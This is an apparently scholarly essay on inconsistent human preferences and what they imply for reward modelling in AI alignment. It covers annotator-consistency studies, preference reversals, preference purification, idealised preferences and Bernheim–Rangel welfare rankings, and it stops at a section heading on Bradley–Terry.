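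In PRISM, participants saw up to four models' replies to an opening prompt, then two replies from their favourite model at each later turn (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Ghafouri and colleagues matched pairs by the similarity of the prompts, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt, which people had good reason to score differently. If so, the 56.4% mainly reflects people telling better replies from worse ones. Even in the smaller pool, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs have identical replies.

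The PluriHarms pairs raise a similar doubt. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write versions of each request at eleven levels of harm, then selected 150 requests for 100 people to rate. Nobody rated the same request twice. The 673 pairs of ratings for similar requests come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other in four of the seven. In about 106 of the 240 cases they counted as inconsistent, the rater agreed with them and gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score.

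### What a change of wording does

The three remaining pairs are better evidence because the researchers judged the two versions in each pair to be the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

| Pair of requests | Average score, each version | Differences over 30 points |
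|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 / 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app for security research | 48.2 / 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 / 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. People's scores for the app moved in both directions and the averages barely changed, so averaging over many raters would remove most of the effect. But for the reactor, one wording produced scores 15 points higher on average, and averaging would not remove that difference.

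The two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One asks how to override controls while "ignoring alarms". The other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds like engineering, but the plan includes suppressing the automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests, and it found a significant effect for one pair.

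### Sorting the 44 exact repeats

To find out why people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. They coded each case on the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether different standards of judgement could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts such as misreading, and 1 (2%) as a real but unsettled view.

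In the example of an unsettled view, a person scored a chatbot's agreement with a remark about insurrection leaders 63 and, when asked again, 85. In one example of a non-attitude, a correct answer about whether people may bury a geocache received scores of 89 and 15.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern largely results from how they assigned the categories, since the type of content was one of their criteria, but they count it as evidence that the categories capture something real. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

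Some of these cases may be identical replies shown at the same time rather than repeats over time. In the later turns of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side, and a model's replies to a thank-you tend to vary little. In one case, the reply to a thank-you mentioned the user's investments and received scores of 100 and 50. A reply that specific probably appeared twice on one screen, and the participant might have scored one copy and ignored the other. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would make sense if the slider started in the middle and some people left it there.

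The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. Finding 44 inconsistencies would be alarming in 60 repeats but not in 600.

### Whether consistent raters are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as child harm and privacy, then divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. A lower ratio counts as more consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

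A person can give different scores within a theme without contradicting themselves, because a theme contains both milder and more serious requests. Someone who distinguishes carefully between them will have more varied scores than someone who rates them all as terrible.

Dividing by the person's own overall variation corrects for a rater who scores everything near 100. Her scores vary little within any theme, but they also vary little overall, so the ratio doesn't make her look especially consistent. The division doesn't correct for a rater who reaches the top of the scale only on harmful requests.

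For example, suppose five requests on a harmful theme deserve scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five others deserve 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Ann is strict and adds 30 points to each score, stopping at 100. Ben is lenient and subtracts 30, stopping at 0. On the harmful theme, Ann gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, while Ben gives 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Their scores vary equally over all ten requests, but Ann's ratio is 0.17 and Ben's is 0.53. Ben looks three times as inconsistent as Ann, although each of them applies the same rule every time. The limits of the scale could therefore produce a correlation like the one in PluriHarms by themselves. How much of the −0.65 they explain depends on the individual ratings.

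According to the paper's summary, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, but the detailed results show 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), while using only the *less* consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two (28 of 150), but nobody would apply both filters at once.

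Even 11% could easily arise if every rater were reliable. PluriHarms over-represents borderline requests, with 64% designed to fall in the middle three of its eleven levels of harm. Any filter that keeps the stricter raters will push some of these requests over the threshold for counting as harmful. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether dropping or down-weighting the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

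### Changing the form of the question

People can also contradict themselves when the options stay the same but the way of answering changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered the classic case in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets, one safer and one riskier, are each worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was much less common. Random errors would have produced a more even mixture of the two reversals. The usual explanation is that people start from the amount they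 could win when they name a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose.

AI developers face the same choice of format when they decide whether annotators should score answers one by one or compare them in pairs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of feedback for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. They compared the result implied by each pair's scores with the result of the direct comparison, and the two differed 59% of the time.

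Most of the disagreement between the two formats was partial, with one producing a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of all pairs. The formats picked opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner.

The scores and comparisons also came from different people, 13 annotators for each, so the 59% mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by checking one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others', giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, scores and comparisons agreed 63% of the time. Changing the format seems to have lowered agreement no more than changing the person did, although the scores and comparisons were each pooled from three people, which should have made them agree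 somewhat better.

GPT-3.5 gave both the scores and the comparisons, so its answers don't have this problem, but they still conflicted in 58% of pairs. The format of the judges' feedback also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When human judges compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the judges scored each answer separately, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores.

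### Where people agree almost perfectly

Other studies from 2026 found far more consistency. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of chatbot answers were, on a scale of 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs a second time with the answers swapped. Of the 24 repeated ratings on each measure, 16 matched the original for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. No rating moved by more than one point.

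The repeats came at least 12 items after the originals but within the same round, so the raters may have remembered some of them. The raters were also judging a property of the text and were told not to consider which answer was better, so their judgments depended little on their own preferences.

Rewording instructions can also have little effect. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators rated 650 items under paraphrased instructions, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. An earlier study it cites found a drop from 0.81 to 0.72.

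The highest figure comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Nine people used a 0–100 scale to score 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Nobody scored an answer twice, but the scores couldn't have matched so closely if they were mostly noise.

Such high agreement is unusual. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven.

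Part of the explanation may be how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 27 points, because some are fine and others are gibberish, two raters' scores will have a correlation of 27²/(27² + 5²), or 0.967. If the same two people, rating just as carefully, score answers whose quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.5. A weak model answering questions about facts and mathematics can easily produce the wider spread, while modern chatbots often produce pairs of answers that are both good.

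People are therefore most likely to give the same answer again when the differences are large, when they are applying a stated standard and when little time has passed. The memory study had fairly subtle differences, asked for personal preferences and waited three days. Because the studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which matters most. Giving the same people both kinds of task with the same delay would help.

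### Why consistent answers can still mislead

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. An answer can show most of these signs even if it originated arbitrarily.

In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and say whether they would buy various products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy one. Those with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for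 an ordinary one.

The researchers called this *coherent arbitrariness*. Each student's prices made sense relative to one another, but their overall level depended on an irrelevant number. In further experiments, people said how much they would want to be paid for listening to an unpleasant noise. They consistently asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but those who had first considered a higher sum kept asking for more than those who had first considered a lower one.

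A learner couldn't detect the starting number's influence from one student's prices alone, because they are orderly, predict what she will buy, and would probably be similar if she were asked again soon afterwards. It could detect the influence only by giving different people different starting numbers. The student's ranking of the products is still reliable, since the starting number hardly affected it, but her prices are not reliable evidence of how much money a keyboard is worth to her.

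Consistent answers also don't show that someone understood the question as the researcher meant it. Annotators who interpret "helpful" differently may each apply their own interpretation consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that none of their consistency checks would detect this. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the instructions, or testing whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

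When Qiu and colleagues' raters judged similarity of meaning a second time, they never moved more than one point from their own earlier rating, but two different raters were more than one point apart in 18.5% of comparisons. Each rater seems to have had a stable idea of what counts as the same meaning, though that idea differed between raters.

AI judges can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Tiwari had two language models score the same 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score. Llama-3-8B, the more consistent model, scored the answers an average of 23 points higher than people did, compared with 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

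## Arguments for and against a true preference behind inconsistent choices

How often people repeat their answers doesn't settle whether they have a true preference, so researchers who assume one need other reasons. They have offered four reasons, which support different senses of "true preference".

| Justification | Main claim | Sense of "true preference" it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | A fixed utility predicts choices well enough to be worth assuming | A latent variable |
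| Discovery | Practice and real stakes bring out a stable preference the person already had | What she would choose without mistakes |
| Purification | Inconsistent choices combine a consistent preference with errors, which an economist can remove | What she would choose without mistakes |
| Idealisation | What matters is what she would want with full information and good reasoning | What she would endorse on reflection |

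### A fixed utility as a useful fiction

An economist can assume that people maximise utility without believing that they have utility functions in their heads. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in 1953. An expert billiards player shoots as if he were solving equations of motion, so a model that solves those equations predicts his shots even if he doesn't know them. Infante and colleagues, who reject preference purification, see practical merit in using this approach for prediction. Standard utility theory is often roughly right about what people buy, and economists can add a term for a psychological influence and measure how much it improves the predictions.

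The mug experiment shows a limit of this defence. The median student valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, and at $7.12 when selling it. Suppose a model gives the mug a single true value v, which a student multiplies by c when choosing and by s when selling. The model fits if c·v = 3.12 and s·v = 7.12. These two equations have three unknowns, so any positive v fits the data.

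| True value v | Multiplier when choosing | Multiplier when selling | Who is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.12 | 1 | 2.28 | Sellers |
| $4.71 | 0.66 | 1.51 | Both |
| $7.12 | 0.44 | 1 | Choosers |

All three rows predict the same answers, so any of them works for forecasting the trade in mugs. But someone who has broken a student's mug and wants to pay her what it was worth to her needs to know v.

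The usual psychological explanation is that selling makes people think about losing the mug, choosing makes them think about gaining it, and losses weigh more heavily than gains. This accounts for both figures without using v, so it doesn't show which row is right. Economists who treat loss aversion as a bias are choosing the first row because standard theory has no loss aversion, but that doesn't show what the students truly prefer.

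Infante and colleagues suggest calling this kind of fitting *regularisation*. An economist who maps unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address. If someone has two homes, the economist picks one, without claiming that it is the person's true home. Similarly, a doctor treating an unconscious patient might fit a consistent utility function to the patient's inconsistent survey answers because the doctor needs one to make a decision. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, as long as nobody claims that the patient had those preferences all along.

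### Preferences that practice brings out

The economist Charles Plott did make that stronger claim in his 1996 *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what those preferences imply in an unfamiliar task. Their first choices are impulsive and partly random. With feedback and something real at stake, their choices become stable and reflect what they wanted all along.

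If Plott is right, the gap between the two valuations of the mug should shrink as people learn. In 2005 he and Kathryn Zeiler reported that the gap for mugs disappeared when they explained the pricing procedure carefully, gave people paid practice and kept the answers anonymous. John List found something similar among traders of sports memorabilia. Casual collectors tended to keep whichever item he had given them, while experienced dealers were much more willing to swap.

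Some of the original gap may therefore have come from a mistake. People used to haggling may ask for more than the least they would accept, which makes sense when haggling. But in experiments like these, the seller's answer affects only whether she sells, not the price she gets, so overstating her minimum can only lose her a sale she would have wanted.

But misunderstanding doesn't explain every such gap. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated Plott and Zeiler's procedure in 2011. Like Plott and Zeiler, they found no gap for mugs, but they found a clear one for the lottery tickets that people had priced in the same sessions.

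Practice can also create the preference it seems to reveal. Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer ran repeated markets in 2003 and found that people's valuations tended to move towards the previous round's price, although that price gave no information about how much the item was worth to them. Two groups that happened to start with different prices could then settle on different stable valuations. An economist who saw only one group would think its members had discovered their preferences.

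Stable choices after practice therefore support a latent variable, but they do not show that practice has removed mistakes. The hypothesis also gives little reason to assume a true preference behind most chatbot preference data, because annotators rarely find out whether the answer they picked would have served them well.

### Treating inconsistency as a mistake

Preference purification is the most ambitious of the economists' defences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made it famous in *Nudge* (2008) with the example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", even though their choices depend on her display. Their standard is what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and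 complete self-control.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives purification a more careful foundation. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of options after considering everything she thinks relevant. This ranking is a judgement backed by reasons, so it can be wrong. If she ranks cake above fruit only because the cake is nearer the front, and agrees that position is irrelevant, her ranking is mistaken. Hausman would have economists correct for flaws such as inattention, inertia and addiction before using preferences as evidence of what is good for people. He doesn't think satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well.

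Correcting a mistake is easy to justify when the options have an objective ranking. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers who sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs. Suppose one tariff costs £100 a year plus 25p a unit, and another has no fixed charge but costs 30p a unit. A household that uses 3,000 units pays £850 on the first and £900 on the second. If it picks the second, it has made a £50 mistake, because everyone wants to pay less for the same electricity. There is no similar objective standard for deciding which of the two valuations of the mug is mistaken.

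Gambles are an intermediate case, because many economists believe expected utility theory is the right way to choose between them. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed using the theory to correct people's choices. Infante and colleagues test the proposal on the Allais paradox, in which one of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
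|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. If $0 has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of u, then choosing Gamble 1 requires 1 > 0.1u + 0.89, so u must be below 1.1. Choosing Gamble 4 requires 0.1u > 0.11, so u must be above 1.1. No value of u allows both choices.

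Bleichrodt and his colleagues would fit a model in which people weight probabilities unevenly, so that going from 99% to 100% matters more than going from 10% to 11%. They would then keep the fitted utilities and replace the uneven weights with the true probabilities. With a standard estimate of the weights, anyone whose u is between about 1.05 and 1.47 makes the two paradoxical choices. If Ann's u is 1.3, the correction implies that she really prefers Gamble 2 and that taking the certain $500,000 was a mistake.

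Infante and colleagues reply that Ann hasn't made the mistake this correction is supposed to remove. She behaves *as if* she had false beliefs about the probabilities, but she has just read them, and if asked how likely a 1% outcome was, she would answer 1%. The correction assumes that expected utility theory describes how people reason when they reason well, but the theory at best roughly describes what they choose.

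The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory, made the same two choices when he first saw the problem. He then laid out the tickets as in the table and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference within either pair, so both choices depended only on whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, so he kept Gamble 1 and changed his mind about Gamble 4. The formula would make the opposite correction for someone with Ann's utilities. Both corrections restore consistency, so consistency alone doesn't show which choice was mistaken.

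### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the person may not act on them because of distraction, misinformation or weak resolve, which all belong to the shell. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the inner agent would have chosen. In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that the phrase stands for an assumed capacity to reason, without errors, to preferences that don't depend on context, and that economists don't mean it as a literal description of people.

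They don't think psychology supports that assumption. Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking may seem to support it if slow thinking is treated as the inner agent. But deliberate thinking evolved later, on top of automatic thinking, and may mainly help with problems that automatic thinking can't handle. There is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. Kahneman pointed out that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

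To test whether a true preference lies behind inconsistent choices, Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. They then give him the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and every fact in every database, and call him SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

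One could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a preference wherever one is missing, perhaps arbitrarily. That wouldn't help the cafeteria director, who wants to know what Joe prefers now.

The same argument applies to the mug. The students in the experiment already had enough intelligence and willpower to understand a coffee mug. A student could know all about the mug, feel losing it more strongly than gaining it, and have no further fact that would settle how strongly she ought to feel.

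### Whether regret identifies the mistake

In *On the Econ within*, a comment on the critique, Hausman (2016) agrees that people have no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. He describes Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. From these facts we can infer that Joe really prefers fruit, without any theory of how a perfect reasoner would weigh cake against health. Hausman also suggests that economists could elicit preferences in settings that present the options without bias.

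Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe in more detail. He cares about his health but also values small pleasures, and he thinks a good life has room for both spontaneity and keeping resolutions. When he sees the cake in the cafeteria, he decides that this is a time for spontaneity. Later he looks at his waistline in the mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he hadn't brought enough money for it, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which self is the true one doesn't help, because he may answer differently in the cafeteria and at the mirror.

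A field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen suggests that real people shift in this way. Workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch. Present hunger is a poor reason to choose a Mars bar for next week, so the inconsistency looks irrational, but that doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

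As for an unbiased setting, choosing between Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets and pricing them both look like fair methods, yet they give different rankings.

Purification can avoid the inner agent by defining purified preferences in terms of coherence instead of reasoning. This defence builds on the philosopher John Broome's account of rationality. A person's purified preferences are those of an imagined version of her whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are coherent and differ from hers as little as possible. The mental process that would get her there doesn't matter. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit and believes that the choice is up to him. He is then incoherent unless he intends to choose the fruit. Replacing his intention to have the cake with an intention to choose the fruit would make him coherent, and this doesn't require a rational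 chooser inside him.

However, Joe would be just as coherent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy. To choose between the two options, an economist has to use outside knowledge, such as the fact that good health usually makes people's lives go better. That is reasonable if, as Hausman holds, preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone. But the case for fruit then rests partly on what is good for people in general. The mug case is even harder, because a student could become consistent by lowering her selling price to $3.12 or by raising her choosing price to $7.12, and no general truth about welfare favours either change.

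She might also deny that she was inconsistent. The economist Michael Bacharach pointed out that decision theory doesn't determine which options count as the same. If she sees giving up a mug she owns and going without one she never had as different outcomes, she can coherently price them differently. She could then have true preferences that depend on context. This defence must have limits. If every change of context created a new option, no two choices could conflict, so no choices could count as evidence against the claim that she has a true preference.

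In *Permissible preference purification*, Abrahamson (2024) accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but argues that economists can still use them as a standard if they find out why a person's choice changed. If Joe took the cake because a pillar hid the fruit, the director can justifiably correct the choice. If the display reminded him that he enjoys an occasional treat, she has no mistake to correct. This rule is workable when a pillar hides the fruit, but it is harder to apply to a student selling her mug, because we would still have to decide whether a feeling of loss is a reason to ask for a higher price or an obstacle to thinking clearly.

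The two prices may also be more precise than anything the students had in mind. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, objects that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. If Ann feels only that a mug is worth a few dollars, she has to pick a point in a vague range when asked for an exact price, and she may pick one nearer the top when she is selling. Neither $3.12 nor $7.12 would then be her true valuation, and neither would be a mistake.

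### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Savage corrected his choices himself, so his correction has more authority than one made by an economist's formula. In an experiment published in 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether other people would do the same. They first asked participants which of several rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow, with payments that depended on their answers. The rules included transitivity and the principle behind Savage's argument. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider.

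Many participants accepted the rules and revised their choices to fit them. This is the best evidence for purification, because it shows that some inconsistencies are mistakes by the person's own standards. It also weakens the claim that economists call choices errors only because their theory can't explain them.

The evidence supports some uses of purification better than others. A participant who learns that her choices form a cycle knows that at least one must change, but she still has to decide which, and her decision may reflect a new preference she formed to resolve the conflict. The experiment also doesn't justify an economist making the change for her. When Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against Savage's principle, many still rejected it, so asking people to reconsider may put some pressure on them to agree with the rule.

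A rule can also appeal to someone in the abstract but have little to do with what she likes in particular cases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual ones. Their relative priorities among seven attributes added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length, which had the most weight in their ratings. The survey hadn't asked about length, though, and people's own written requests for longer or shorter responses did track how much length mattered to them.

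About a quarter of participants asked in writing at least once for longer or more detailed responses, so for them length wasn't simply an influence they would disown if they noticed it. This is evidence against purifying these ratings by treating the stated priorities as the true preferences and the weight on length as a bias. These participants may have learned what they wanted only by seeing examples.

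### What a better-informed person would want

Idealisation replaces people's present preferences with those they would have on informed reflection, so it doesn't require any underlying consistency in their present preferences. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi called these informed preferences people's true preferences.

Treating a person's true preference as what they would want if they were better informed works well when they lack one important fact. The philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want clear fluids, and a friend who brought him those would be serving Lonnie's own aim of feeling better.

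Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to all of humanity in 2004. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on our *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky named three ways extrapolation could go badly: a person's wishes could develop in several different directions (*spread*), contradict each other (*muddle*), or end up so far from her present views that she would struggle to understand them (*distance*).

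Joe's extrapolated wishes could vary widely. He might reach one conclusion if he learned about heart disease before remembering his grandmother's cakes, and another if he remembered the cakes first. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would then have no single wish to act on, although it could still act on whatever all the conclusions had in common.

Two philosophers have argued that full information is a problem even for one person whose preferences don't vary. David Sobel argued in 1994 that an idealised person has to know what two ways of life are like from the inside to compare them fairly. But some lives depend on not knowing about others. A person who grows up in an Amish community and knows little of the outside world has experiences that nobody could have while remembering a hundred other lives. Even if the idealised person could live each life in turn, forget it and finally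 recover all the memories at once, we have no reason to expect that she would remember each life as she experienced it, or that the order wouldn't affect her.

Sobel also worried that such a person might look down on ordinary lives. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. Someone with far more knowledge might feel the same about living as one of us, and her wish to die would be a poor guide to what is good for us.

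Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. A version of Joe who could appreciate every possible life would need a very different character from his, because what people notice and enjoy depends on their personalities. Joe could then reasonably ask why that person's preferences should count as his own.

Railton had already offered a partial answer, which is to ask what the idealised person would want for her actual self. The idealised person knows every street and doesn't need a map, but she would want her actual self to have one. This accounts for differences in what the two need, but it doesn't answer Rosati's objection, because it still relies on the idealised person to care about the right things on behalf of her actual self.

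These objections are strongest against *full* information. Telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated won't change his character, and he can confirm afterwards that the advice helped. As we add more facts, more time to think and better habits of thought, the result depends more on how we add them, and the actual person is less able to check it.

### Lower ratings for a tool that helped

A writing experiment shows how hard it can be to choose between following a person's answer and doing what benefits her. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 297 people wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, half used a version that made them specify their goal and break the task into parts before it wrote a draft, and the others used an ordinary chat window. Everyone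 used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

| | With planning questions | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Reported workload, first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Recalled topic of first brief three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled topic of second brief three days later | 54% | 38% |

People who had answered the planning questions rated the assistant about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control, yet they wrote slightly better briefs. A language model that graded the text without its formatting scored their first briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale and their second briefs 0.07 points higher. Human graders found an advantage of about 0.44 points in a sample of the briefs, but they saw the formatting, and the planning questions had led people to use more headings.

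The evidence on memory is weaker. Only about half the participants returned for the recall test, and the estimates are imprecise. Kewenig and colleagues also didn't preregister the study, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to their analysis in advance.

Training an assistant on these helpfulness ratings would teach it to drop the planning questions. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns more generally that current methods rely on signals of immediate satisfaction, which can favour instant gratification over people's long-term welfare.

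The lower ratings may not have been mistakes, however. The questions took people 11.5 minutes, worth about £3.80 at the study's rate of £20 an hour, and the gain in quality was small by the language model's measure. Someone who rated the assistant lower may have judged correctly that the improvement wasn't worth the effort. Or they may not have noticed any improvement, since nobody used both versions for the same brief or saw the graders' scores.

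These explanations predict different reactions to the missing information. Researchers could show people briefs written with each version, along with the grades, the time taken and the recall scores, and ask which assistant they would use next time. If most chose the version with planning questions, the low ratings would be mistakes in the same sense as choosing the more expensive tariff. If most still chose the ordinary assistant, the ratings would have reflected what they wanted. The researchers would also have to decide when to ask, because people may weigh effort against quality differently just after spending 28 minutes on a brief than three days later, when they are trying to remember what they wrote.

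## Inference without one consistent ranking

Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria puts at the front. A learner doesn't have to decide which choice shows his true preference. It can keep only the comparisons that never change, combine several conflicting rankings, accept preferences that form a cycle, or aim at something other than preferences. These approaches assume less about Joe but leave more undecided about what to do for him.

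### Comparisons that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if a person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the *frame*. A frame is a way of presenting the choice that shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf.

Suppose the cafeteria sells four snacks. When cake and crisps are at the front, Joe ranks them cake, crisps, fruit, yoghurt. When fruit and yoghurt are at the front, he ranks them fruit, yoghurt, cake, crisps. Both rankings put cake above crisps and fruit above yoghurt, but they disagree about the other four pairs, so the rule leaves those unranked. An assistant ordering for Joe would avoid crisps and yoghurt, but it would need another reason to choose between cake and fruit. It could ask him, but the way it asks is also a frame that could influence his answer.

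If a student gave both median valuations, the rule would rank the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12. Someone who broke her mug would know only that fair compensation lies between those figures.

The resulting ranking can be incomplete, but it can't run in a circle if the data include what Joe picks when offered all the options in that circle. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. Offered all three, Joe could never choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But he has to choose something, so the three comparisons can't all hold. With only pairwise choices, as in most RLHF data, the rule can produce a circle.

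The word "never" also makes the rule too sensitive to mistakes. Suppose Joe prefers cake to crisps in every frame but grabs the wrong packet 5% of the time. After 20 choices, there is a 64% chance that he has slipped at least once, and the rule then drops the comparison. More data helps a Bradley–Terry learner, but under this rule it gradually removes comparisons from the ranking. Changing "never" to "rarely" would help, but the learner would then need a model of how often people slip.

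The opposite problem arises when people make the same mistake in every frame. Carl buys cigarettes whenever he runs out, so the rule ranks buying them above walking past, even if he wants to quit. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no rule can rank more pairs than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice. But they let an economist exclude some choices beforehand, such as those made when the presentation confused the person. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that excluding any choices this way, such as those driven by addiction, relies on ideas about what is good or reasonable that preferences themselves don't supply.

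The economist also has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time of the choice belongs to the frame because it is part of the act of choosing. They accept that economists will classify some features differently.

### How Bradley–Terry combines conflicting preferences

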